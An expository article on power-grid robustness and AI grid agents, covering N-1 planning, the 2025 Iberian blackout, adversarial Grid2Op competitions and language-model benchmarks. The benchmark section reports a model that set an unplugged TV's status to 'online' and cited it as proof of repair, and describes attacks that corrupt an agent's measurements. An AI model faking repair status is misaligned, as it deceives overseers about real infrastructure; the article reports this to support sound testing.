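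The agent may also learn the wrong lesson. After one trip at 85 percent on a hot day, it might conclude that this relay is faulty, that all relays are, or that lines fail in the heat. To find out which, it would have to load the line to 85 percent on a cool day and risk another outage. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't try random decisions on these patients, so they have to rely on causal knowledge they already have.

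Learning about a condition also helps only if that condition returns or resembles a later one. A car that faces a million very rare hazards will almost never meet the same one twice, so it benefits only from lessons that also apply to other hazards.

Some failures leave no time to learn. An agent that acts every five minutes has no chance to act during a cascade that lasts two. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need some online learning wherever they can't learn an adequate model in advance, but that the speed of interaction with the environment will limit it. In a fast cascade, the agent can rely only on spare capacity it kept beforehand to prevent a blackout and on its ability to recover to shorten one. Adaptation is more useful against slow changes and repeated faults, such as a relay that trips every hot afternoon, provided that the grid survives the first fault.

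## How power grids prepare for failures, and what their lists leave out

Long before anyone trained AI agents to help them, grid operators had to plan for failures that spread too fast for any response. They keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any single component on a list. Engineers have defined robustness this way for decades, so there is good evidence of where a finite list works and where it fails.

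### What a grid has to keep in balance

A power grid stores almost no energy, so generators must supply what customers use at every moment. In Europe, large generators turn in step to produce current at 50 cycles a second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. If the frequency falls too far, automatic devices cut off some customers to restore the balance.

Each line also has a heat limit. Suppose a line carrying 100 megawatts (MW) disconnects, or "trips", and 60 percent of its power shifts to a neighbour that already carries 50 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. The neighbour now carries 110 MW and will soon trip too, which is how a cascade begins. In July 2025 a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt (kV) line in the Czech Republic. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) that generation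 in one part of the system dropped unexpectedly a few minutes later, and overloads grew across the grid.

Voltage has to stay within a band, which for 400 kV lines in most of Europe is 380 to 420 kV. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment in every cycle of the current and does no net work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so they tend to raise the voltage.

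### Surviving any single loss

A contingency is the loss of a component that planners consider in advance. They call it credible if they think it likely enough to prepare for. Their list of credible contingencies normally includes the loss of each major line, transformer and generator, plus some joint losses with an obvious common cause, such as two lines on the same towers. A grid is N-1 secure if flows and voltages stay within their limits after any one contingency on the list. This is the worst-case criterion applied to a finite list, with a pass-or-fail result.

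Operators can apply the N-1 rule without estimating how often each component fails, and a failed check points to a remedy, such as moving power off a particular line. After a component is actually lost, operators rearrange the grid so that it can survive the next loss. N-1 therefore also protects against a series of failures, if they are far enough apart for operators to make these changes.

To check the rule, a program removes one component from a model of the grid, calculates the new flows and voltages, and repeats this for the next component. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that control rooms typically run such tools every five or ten minutes. A program can save time by first estimating the flow on line l after the loss of line k as

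new flow on l = f_l + d_lk × f_k,

where f_l and f_k are the flows before the loss and d_lk is the share of k's flow that moves to l. In the example above, this gives 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 110 MW. The program then does the full calculation only for the cases that look worst. This shortcut finds overloads but ignores voltage.

### Why planners stop at one

A test grid that researchers often use has 186 lines. The number of ways to lose one, two or three of them is

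- one line: 186
- two lines: 186 × 185 / 2 = 17,205
- three lines: 186 × 185 × 184 / 6 = 1,055,240

A grid that survives each of the 186 single losses may still fail when two occur together. Suppose three parallel lines, each limited to 60 MW, share a flow of 100 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 50 MW each. If two trip, the last one carries all 100 MW and overloads.

Computing time only partly explains why operators stop at single losses. If each calculation took a hundredth of a second (an invented figure), one processor could check the single losses in 2 seconds, the pairs in 3 minutes and the triples in 3 hours. With 36 processors, the triples would take 5 minutes.

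Acting on the results costs much more. The three parallel lines can together carry at most 120 MW if the grid must survive any single loss, but only 60 MW if it must survive any double loss. To make up the difference, the operator would have to build more lines or run more expensive generators closer to customers.

Planners accept the weaker rule because unrelated failures seldom coincide. Suppose each of the 186 lines fails once in five years on average, independently of the others, and operators need 15 minutes to rearrange the grid after a failure. Some line fails about 37 times a year, but a second failure follows within 15 minutes only about once in 25 years. Two more failures follow within that time about once in 48,000 years.

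These figures hold only if failures are independent. But a storm can bring down several lines in an hour, and in a cascade each failure causes the next. Planners can add known links between failures to the list, but the calculation gives no protection against links they leave out.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a sunny Monday. The morning had been unremarkable, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the expert panel's final report. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier findings, also describes wind and solar output as typical for a spring day.

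In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice, for several minutes each time. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within Spain's limits. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, during the low-voltage phases of the oscillations.

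ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine give the following sequence for the last minute and a half.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, cutting off 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, cutting off 928 MW |
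| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The large renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect of the first event in the table. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so a drop of 500 MW removed about 100 units of absorption. When the Granada transformer tripped, it disconnected plants that had been absorbing another 165 units. The voltage rose again, other plants tripped to prevent damage, and each trip removed more absorption.

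Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for generation shortages, when cutting off customers helps. Here the problem was high voltage, and EPRI thinks that cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further.

The panel found no single cause. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Only about 58 percent of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch the rest on by hand, which took too long. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, but some generators were not required to stay connected above that voltage. Many protective relays did not comply with the rules, and some tripped below the required voltage. Rooftop solar panels, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also switched off.

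WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not explain some trips because the owners had no fault recordings, and that imprecise clocks made the exact order of events hard to establish.

The panel called the blackout the first of its kind. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) specifies that generators had never before disconnected one after another while voltage rose before a blackout in continental Europe.

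### Had the grid passed its test?

The trade publication Digital Substation reports that all the operators' coordination calculations that morning found the grid N-1 secure. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), says that, according to the final report, every analysis met the security criteria. Red Eléctrica has a stake in this finding, but Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) similarly describes the panel's earlier report, in which regional coordination centres had found no N-1 violations during operational planning.

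So the grid had passed its test on paper, but that doesn't prove it could have survived any single loss at 12:32. One transformer tripped at 12:32:57, and within 21 seconds Spain had lost about 2,000 MW of generation at its large plants. If the first trip set off the others, the grid failed N-1 in practice, because surviving a loss includes surviving its consequences. But the voltage was already rising, so the transformer trip may have been only one of several causes.

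Red Eléctrica instead counts at least nine wrongful disconnections and so calls the event "at least an N-9", far beyond anything the rule covers. This is reasonable as a statement about who broke the rules, but a test that covers only lawful behaviour is a poor forecast of what the grid will do. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that the operator's daily calculations always assumed that generators complied with the regulations, so the grid had passed under an assumption that turned out to be false.

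The result also affected how the operator ran the grid. One generator scheduled to help control the voltage in southern Spain became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another replaced it overnight. The next morning, according to ESIG, the operator carried out security assessments and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

Even a listed contingency can cause a blackout if the operator's model of the grid is wrong. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil in which a single 500 kV line tripped and started a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people. N-1 covers the loss of one line, but the operator's models of wind and solar plants were inaccurate, so it did not know the risk.

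### Unforeseen, or merely untested?

The Iberian blackout best fits the sense of "unbounded" in which some conditions lie outside the simulator's settings. A list of component losses can include the loss of nine particular plants, but even with just 186 components, there are about 600 trillion ways to lose nine. Checking them all at a hundredth of a second each would take about 190,000 years, and nothing on the list would distinguish the nine that mattered. Those nine were likely to fail together because each trip affected the voltage at the next plant's relay.

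Albustami and Taha explain that the usual N-1 calculation misses this mechanism because it checks the steady voltages on the transmission grid after a loss. Many relays instead measure the voltage inside a plant or behind a transformer, and may act within a fraction of a second. The Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit.

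The task distribution was also shifting. In March 2025, Spain had switched from hourly to 15-minute intervals for trading power, and some renewable plants changed their output abruptly when prices changed. On the day of the blackout, fewer large generators that could control the voltage were running than on any other day that year. Data on grid behaviour from five years earlier would have been a poor guide to conditions that morning.

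Critics reply that engineers already knew about all the conditions that led to the blackout. On 22 April, six days before it, the voltage in southwestern Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, in places to more than 440 kV, and some customers' equipment disconnected. Two days later it fell just as fast. EPRI cites these events as evidence that rapid voltage changes were a known risk, and adds that nearly all grids with a large share of renewables stopped running renewable plants at a fixed power factor ten to twenty years ago. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and because they own power stations in Spain, they benefit if attention turns to the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by researchers in Britain, also concludes that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Red Eléctrica itself had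 identified the lack of voltage control by renewables and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

A suitable test is also technically possible. For each possible event, Albustami and Taha's method calculates the voltage at every relay in the seconds that follow, predicts which relays will trip, and searches for a fast action that would prevent it. They tried it on four standard test grids and a grid with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. It flagged every event that led to a further trip within the period it examined. However, they built it after the blackout, when they knew what to look for, and it needs relay settings that operators often lack. But it identifies the plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion, which would have been a useful warning in Spain.

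The critics are right that calling the event the "first of its kind" does not show that nobody could have foreseen it. Planners could have tested a case in which some generators do not comply with the rules, instead of assuming that all of them do, without knowing the exact sequence of events. It is much less clear that they would have picked this combination of faults from all the others they might have tested, or paid to guard against it.

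Small incidents can reveal such faults early if operators record them. The panel recommended a check after every unexpected generator trip, even in normal operation. Thresholds also affect which incidents are recorded. According to a chapter of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain exceeded 110 percent of its nominal value for only 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and the oscillations earlier that day met none of its criteria.

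### Why average losses are hard to estimate

Deciding how much to spend on preventing such blackouts requires an estimate of their expected cost. Blackout sizes make this unusually difficult because they have a heavy tail: the chance of a blackout falls slowly as its size increases. A common model is the Pareto distribution,

P(C > c) = (c / c₀)^(−α), for c ≥ c₀,

where C is the cost of a blackout, c₀ the smallest cost that counts as large, and α the tail index. If α = 1, a blackout ten times as large is one tenth as likely. The mean is αc₀/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The standard deviation is infinite if α is 2 or less.

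*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found a tail index of about 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outages at five local utilities in the United States over 6 to 17 years. Their estimates of the tail index α ranged from 0.73 to 1.47, so under this model the standard deviation was infinite for all five utilities, and the mean was also infinite for most of them.

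Even a finite mean can be nearly impossible to estimate from a sample. Take α = 1.2 and c₀ = 1, which give a true mean of 6. The share of the expected loss that comes from the largest fraction p of blackouts is

p^(1 − 1/α) = p^(1/6).

The largest 1 percent of blackouts therefore account for 46 percent of the expected loss. A record of 100 blackouts has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these, in which case its average loss will be about 3.2, roughly half the true average. It also has a 10 percent chance of containing a blackout from the largest 0.1 percent. Such a blackout causes a loss of at least 316, which alone adds more than 3 to the record's average.

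A longer record helps only slowly. The largest millionth of blackouts still accounts for 10 percent of the expected loss, and a record of a million blackouts has a 37 percent chance of including none that large. One of the utilities Ahmad and Dobson studied had 35 large outages a year, so it would need more than 28,000 years to record a million.

Estimating α and then using the formula for the mean does not solve the problem. With 100 blackouts and a true α of 1.2, the estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.12. A 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.96 to 1.44, so the mean could be anything from 3.3 to infinity.

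Researchers disagree about whether the mean is infinite. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that it is finite, because methods that look only at the largest blackouts give a higher α than methods that fit the whole record. It attributes the heavy tail to the sizes of cities, which follow a similar distribution. An infinite mean is also physically impossible, because a blackout cannot affect more than all of a grid's customers or last longer than people depend on the grid.

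A physical limit on the cost of a blackout makes less practical difference than one might expect. Ahmad and Dobson capped the cost at the level of a total blackout lasting a month. Under the capped Pareto model, the standard error of the estimated mean was still 66 to 170 percent of the mean, even with hundreds of large outages on record. They conclude that conditional value at risk cannot be applied to such data because, like the mean, it averages over the tail. The measure can still be used for simulated agents whose scores have a lower limit.

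One proposal is to report how often large outages occur, together with either α or the average logarithm of their cost. Hundreds of outages are enough to estimate these figures well. The figures are useful for tracking whether a grid is becoming more dangerous, but less useful for deciding how much to spend. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in cost from $1 million to $10 million counts the same as a rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, although the second adds a thousand times as much damage.

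## Tests of AI agents on simulated power grids

Large blackouts are too rare on real grids to train an agent on, but a simulator can produce thousands in a day. In 2019 the French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which since 2020 have used Grid2Op, the simulator from the 14-substation example. Much of the evidence about the robustness of grid agents comes from these competitions and from later tests on the same software.

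### What the agent sees and does

At every five-minute step, the agent sees the complete state of the simulated grid: the flow on each line, the generation and demand at each substation, which busbar each element is on, and how long any disconnected line has to stay out. It can switch lines on or off, move elements between busbars, change the output of generators and, on some grids, charge or discharge batteries. By default it may change only one substation and one line per step, and it then has to wait before changing the same equipment again. It can also simulate an action before taking it. The run ends as soon as any customer or generator loses its connection.

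The simulator does part of the operator's job by controlling voltage and balancing generation with demand, which leaves the agent to prevent overloaded lines (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). This simplification is sensible for studying congestion, but even a perfect record in these competitions would be no evidence that an agent could stop a collapse like the Iberian one, which spread through rising voltage.

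### An opponent with ten lines to cut

In the first competition of 2020, lines went out of service only for planned maintenance or because they overloaded. The second, held with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, added a simulated opponent that cuts lines without warning. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) describe its rules in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. Once a day, at a random moment, the opponent disconnects one line for four hours. It picks line i at time t with a probability proportional to

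ρ_i,t / α_i,

where ρ_i,t is the line's current as a share of its thermal limit and α_i is the average of that share over time. Suppose one line is at 80 percent of its limit, as usual, and another is at 60 percent, twice its usual 30. The second is then twice as likely to go. The opponent therefore favours lines that are unusually busy, without attacking the same few every day.

It can cut only 10 of the grid's 59 lines. All 10 were also on the maintenance schedule, so every agent had already dealt with the planned loss of each one. Omnes and colleagues chose them for that reason, to keep the competition from becoming too hard.

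With 288 steps in a day and ten lines to choose from, the opponent has roughly 10²⁴ possible attack timetables for a week. An agent will almost never face the same timetable twice, but every attack cuts one of the same ten lines, which the opponent's designers chose. The opponent never cuts two lines at once, trips a generator or corrupts a measurement.

The timing of attacks could also help an agent predict them. With exactly one attack a day, an agent that had just survived one was safe until the next day began. For the 2021 competition, the organisers drew the intervals from a geometric distribution with a mean of about a day, so the time since the last attack no longer helped to predict the next one. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that they also wanted every participant to face equal aggression, and that too fierce an opponent would make the game unrealistic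 and discourage people from entering. These are good reasons for a competition, but there is less need to make a safety test appealing to participants.

### The 2020 robustness track

The competition at NeurIPS attracted more than 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants could train their agents on hundreds of simulated years, and that the organisers then tested each agent on 24 hidden weeks, two for each month. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than an agent that never acts, 80 for reaching the end, and up to 100 for also saving on operating costs. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won the robustness track with an average of 59.26, and the next two teams averaged 46.89 and 44.62. About 15 participants scored above 25, roughly the score of the organisers'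 hand-written expert system.

An average score of 59 could mean that an agent completed three weeks in four and did no better than a passive agent in the rest. The test also covered only 24 weeks. If those weeks were independent draws, an agent that completed all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 12 percent a week, or about six blackouts a year.

In Baidu's agent, a neural network proposed a shortlist of actions, and the agent tried each one in simulation and took the one that left the lines least loaded. When the grid was safe, it moved the substations back to their original layout. The runner-up used a brute-force search to find which of some 70,000 switching actions were ever worth taking, and kept 208. It trained a network to imitate the search and then improved it by reinforcement learning. All of the top ten agents on this track tried actions in simulation first,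 and eight used reinforcement learning. Their advantage would probably shrink on a real grid, where the operator's model can be wrong, as Brazil's was in 2023.

Learning may have contributed less than search. Van der Sar and colleagues report that on a parallel track with a larger grid, an expert system that simply simulated 200 switching actions came second, with 49.32 points against Baidu's 51.06. In the 2022 competition, the agents in second and third place did not use learning. In *PowRL*, Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary (2022) later scored 61.48 on the robustness track with a learned policy limited to 240 actions and a handful of hand-written rules, against 61.05 for Baidu's agent in the same comparison. A gap of 0.43 points over 24 weeks is too small to rank the two agents.

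Omnes and colleagues tested whether training with the opponent made agents more robust by running several agents on both of the 2020 competitions, which differed mainly in the opponent.

| Agent | Trained with the opponent | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
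| A top agent from the earlier competition | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent that had never trained against the opponent lost two thirds of its score. This suggests that the training helped, but it is only one agent, and a different team built it by a different method. Omnes and colleagues don't consider the comparison conclusive either. The third-placed agent has the best score in the table when there are no attacks, so someone who tested only under those conditions would have picked it.

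They also ran a more thorough check, simulating the loss of each of the ten lines in turn at every step of the 24 weeks and recording whether anything else would overload. Each step's score gives 95 percent of the weight to the worst fifth of the lines, here two. The agent loses about 78 percent of the step's score if only one of the ten simulated outages would cause an overload, and 95 percent if two would. The measure falls between an average and a worst case, much like CVaR.

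Baidu's agent had the best average in almost every week. The agents in second and third place did about as badly as the rule that only reconnects lines, although they had beaten it by 42 and 34 points under attack. This is probably because the check is made before the agent can respond, and these agents left the grid exposed but were good at repairing the damage afterwards. That strategy can work against an opponent that cuts one line and then waits, but a fast cascade can be over before the agent's next step.

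### Opponents that learn which line to cut

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an opponent to look for the grid agent's weak points, which a fixed opponent doesn't do. The trained opponent is also a reinforcement-learning agent, and its reward is the negative of the grid agent's. It could attack every 50 steps, or nearly six times a day, choosing from about a sixth of the power lines.

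Without attacks, Baidu's agent survived all 864 steps of the three-day test runs. It survived 155 steps on average against an opponent that attacked heavily loaded lines at random, and 7 steps (35 minutes) against the learned opponent. In most runs across the agents tested, the learned opponent needed only one attack to end the run. In those cases, the agent had been running a grid that was not N-1 secure, meaning that losing a single line could bring it down, unless the agent's own response to the attack made things worse.

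Pan and colleagues trained an opponent to attack the winner of the earlier 2020 competition, then tested it on another agent from the same contest. That agent's average survival fell from 451 steps to 98, so the opponent had learned more than the quirks of one program. The winner survived longer than the other agent without attacks, at 790 steps, but lasted only 18 steps under attack.

They then used such opponents for training. They trained an agent with that earlier winner's method for 100 rounds in calm conditions, then for another 100 against one fixed opponent. Because everything else stayed the same, this is much better evidence than the comparison between teams. The table shows the average number of steps survived, out of 864.

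| Opponent in training | No attacks | Random lines | Heavily loaded lines | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random lines | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Heavily loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent helped in every column, including the one with no attacks. Training against random cuts gave modest protection against random cuts and none against the learned opponent. An agent hardened against a weak opponent can therefore look robust until somebody tests it against a stronger one. Even with the best agent in the table, the grid blacked out after about 28 hours on average.

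Pan and colleagues removed from the opponent's list any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This filter can also remove lines whose loss an agent could have survived by rearranging the grid an hour earlier, and a grid operator would most want those lines in the test.

### Larger grids and longer runs

Competition results are hard to compare because each contest used its own data and each team chose its own inputs and actions. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid* to standardise the tests. It offers 39 tasks on Grid2Op networks with up to 118 substations, and each run lasts a month instead of a week. The main measure is the survival rate, the share of the month the grid keeps operating.

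They tried several standard learning methods, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a policy in small steps so that no single update can ruin it. They also combined each method with one of two rules they developed with grid operators. The idle rule makes the agent do nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. The restoring rule uses those periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time. In the results below, PPO could choose from 50 switching actions, the easiest setting.

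| Grid | Opponent cuts lines | PPO alone | With idle rule | With restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, adding a one-line restoring rule improved an agent's performance from mediocre to nearly perfect. On the largest grid, which included line cuts and batteries, PPO kept the grid running for about a day on its own and about eight days with the rule.

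The fall from 0.99 to 0.28 seems to be due mostly to the size of the grid rather than to the opponent, since the 118-substation grid in the third row was just as hard with no line cuts. Marchesini and colleagues also stopped every training run after 48 hours, which puts methods that need long simulations at a disadvantage, and they took the scores from the end of training rather than from a separate set of months. The figures show how far standard methods get with 48 hours of training, but they are weak evidence about what a well-funded team could achieve.

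A survival rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. An average of 0.28 could come from an agent that has a blackout on the eighth day of every month, or from one that gets through 28 percent of months without a blackout and fails immediately in the rest. An operator could use the second agent if there were some way to tell in advance which months it would get through.

RL2Grid's opponent disconnects a random line. Marchesini and colleagues consider this an inadequate test of N-1 security, and think future environments should try every possible single failure, use an adversary built for the agent under test, or both. If an opponent cuts one random line a day on a grid with 186 lines, a month of testing will reach about 26 of them, each at a single moment. Trying all 186 at each of the month's 8,000 or so steps takes about 1.5 million power-flow calculations, which would take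 one processor about four hours at a hundredth of a second each. That is too slow for training, where an agent may need thousands of simulated months, but easily fast enough for a final test.

The results of Pan and colleagues support the other half of the proposal, since their tailored opponent exposed failures within minutes that random attacks took hours to find. However, if an exhaustive check finds no overloads, then no single loss on the list would have caused one at any step of that run, whereas an adversary that finds none may have missed one.

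### When the measurements are wrong

All of these opponents attack the grid but leave the agent with an accurate view of it. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) instead left the simulated grid alone and corrupted what the agent saw. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness, so they wanted to supply measures. They tested a baseline agent supplied with Grid2Op on the 14-substation grid, over 35 runs of up to four weeks.

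Three programs produced the errors:

- The first imitates ordinary faults. At each step, with a set probability, it picks one measurement and either replaces it with zero or multiplies it by a random factor. The error lasts half an hour on average.
- The second estimates which small changes would make the agent's best action look least attractive, and shifts the measurements accordingly at every step, by up to 10 percent. Earlier research had found that the checks grid operators run on their data don't detect errors of that size.
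- The third learns by trial and error when to interfere and how.

They measured robustness by how much reward the agent lost, how long the grid survived, how many decisions changed, and how much the new decisions differed from the originals. Under the first two programs, the agent kept more than 90 percent of its reward and survival time, except in the harshest version of the first, which added a new fault at every step. Under the third, it kept less than 30 percent of each.

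The learned program did this by changing about 53 decisions in every 1,000. Random faults at every step changed 34 and did far less harm. A tester who counted altered decisions would have rated the two threats fairly similar, but the harm depended on which decisions changed. However, the third program also had cruder tools than the second. It could replace a reading with zero or a very large number, and a simple plausibility check might catch many such readings. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of clever timing from the effect of bigger errors.

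The measures of resilience are less convincing. Tjhay and colleagues recorded how long reward kept falling after a disturbance, how long it took to recover, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves. Recovery took between 33 and 44 hours on average, whichever program caused the disturbances. When they raised the probability of random faults from 20 to 100 percent over five levels, the area was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78. A useful measure should rise more steadily, so either 35 runs are too few or the area doesn't track the damage. The learned program was the most destructive of the three but caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, probably because it caused blackouts. A blackout ends the run and leaves no recovery to record, so a resilience score from such a simulator describes only the disturbances that the grid survived.

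The experiment covered only one agent and one small grid, so its percentages can't be applied to other systems. It is valuable mainly because it adds faulty measurements to the conditions a tester can vary.

### Outages that were absent from training

Few of these tests measure how an agent responds to a failure that was missing from its training. Even the 2020 adaptability track only required agents to interpolate. They trained on five energy mixes, with between 10 and 30 percent renewables, and the organisers then tested them on new mixes within the same range.

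*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* tested neural networks on line outages withheld from their training. The networks were trained to imitate an expert program on the 14-substation grid, both intact and with each of six lines out in turn, and were then tested with either of two other lines out. An ordinary neural network receives the measurements as a list in a fixed order, with zeros for a missing line. A graph neural network passes information along the connections that exist, so its structure changes when a line is out. Of the two kinds of graph network tested, one did better than the ordinary network on familiar outages and the other did worse, but both did better than it on unfamiliar ones.

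The finding makes sense and suggests that the way an agent represents the grid affects how well its training transfers to new outages, but it rests on only two such outages, each the loss of a single line. The agent from the earlier 2020 competition faced something closer to a new type of failure. It had trained only with planned maintenance, and unannounced cuts to the same ten lines lowered its score from 58 to 19.

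Every agent described so far was also tested on the same grid it was trained on. A company that builds a new substation would have to retrain such an agent, or at least test it again.

### Language models as grid engineers

Language models avoid that last problem because they use general knowledge and are not trained on any specific grid. In 2026, several groups tested them on the work that grid engineers do with software tools.

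Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, had models search for dangerous double failures on a simulated grid. The grid has 46 branches (lines and transformers), so 1,035 pairs could fail together. An agent had tools that rank all the pairs by a rough estimate. It could check 80 pairs with an exact calculation and then had to name the 20 worst. The researchers repeated the test at eight levels of demand and generation.

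GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, found 30 percent of the 20 worst pairs of lines on average. Checking 80 random pairs found 8 percent, and a simple script that checked the pairs whose lines were already the most heavily loaded found 52 percent. GPT-5.5 could have matched the script, because one of its tools produces the same ranking. Qwen3.5, an open model, did no better than chance, finding 8 percent, because it chose a tool with a more sophisticated but less effective ranking.

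A smaller model, Command-R, checked some severe cases but submitted no report in seven of eight runs. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing generator output, though they had a tool for this.

The task is artificial in one respect, since a computer can check all 1,035 pairs in seconds. The limit of 80 stands in for larger problems, such as triple failures on a national grid, where nobody can check every combination. The calculation also ignores voltage, so it could miss a pair that sets off a collapse like the Iberian one.

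How well an agent performs depends a lot on the software around its model. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) gave two language models planning tasks at six levels of difficulty, on grids with 100 to 100,000 nodes. They reported in July that the models succeeded only at the two easiest levels, and only on grids of up to 1,000 nodes. Asked to test single failures near a new load, the OpenAI model used up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process) working out what a contingency was, and never sent one to the simulator. The researchers attributed this to missing helper functions and too little reference material, and the failures on larger grids to inefficient code, so on their account the models' reasoning was not the main obstacle.

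By November a new version of the software could handle 10,000 nodes. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) had four language models simulate short circuits on it and the seconds that followed, including the voltage. In all 120 sessions the models issued the right commands and got the same results as a human engineer. But in two sessions one model, in its report, confused the lowest voltage on the whole grid with the voltage at the node under study, and so understated the effect of a new load by a factor of six.

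This is solid evidence that language models can carry out a prescribed test on a large grid, but people had chosen the faults and where to apply them. The double-failure benchmark comes closer to measuring a different skill, searching for faults that nobody has listed.

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tests language models running a house during a blackout, whereas the tests so far concern studies done at a desk. The house was a set of simulated devices controlled by Home Assistant, a real and widely used program. Nine models each had to prepare for an outage, ration the electric car's battery while the power was off, and then return every device to its earlier state. The 810 runs varied in warning time, the battery's starting charge and the faults. When the power returned, devices might be off, reset, wrongly adjusted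 or unreachable.

The best models repaired about 95 percent of the faults and the worst about 20 percent. None of the models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, and there was only one test house, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions, with other simulated houses for practice. Six of the nine models then saved more battery but served less of the critical demand, such as medical equipment. The share of critical demand that Qwen3.8 met fell from 84 to 62 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed a new instruction not to charge the car during an outage, and kept following it after the power returned.

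A television plug had not reconnected after the outage, and GPT-5 mini could not bring it back. The model published a message that set the plug's status to "online", then cited that status as proof of the repair. A tester who relied on the same status would have counted the plug as fixed. On a grid, an agent could similarly mark a dead line as back in service, and later calculations would then include a line that carries no power. A test can guard against this only if it takes its readings from a source the agent cannot change.

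## Deploying agents on a real grid

Nobody can list every failure that a real grid may produce, so no test can prove that an agent will handle them all. The main argument for using one anyway is that it doesn't need to handle every failure if other safeguards limit the harm it can do. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) call it a paradox that a system with more autonomy needs more structure around it. They would widen an agent's authority only where each kind of assurance has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person to take over.

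A grid agent could work under four such limits at every five-minute step:

1. A program checks that the grid is within a stated range of conditions. If it isn't, a simple fallback controller takes over.
2. The agent proposes an action from a permitted list.
3. A simulator calculates the result and rejects any action that would overload a line, either at once or after the loss of any single component.
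4. A human operator approves or rejects the action. If nobody answers in time, the fallback controller acts.

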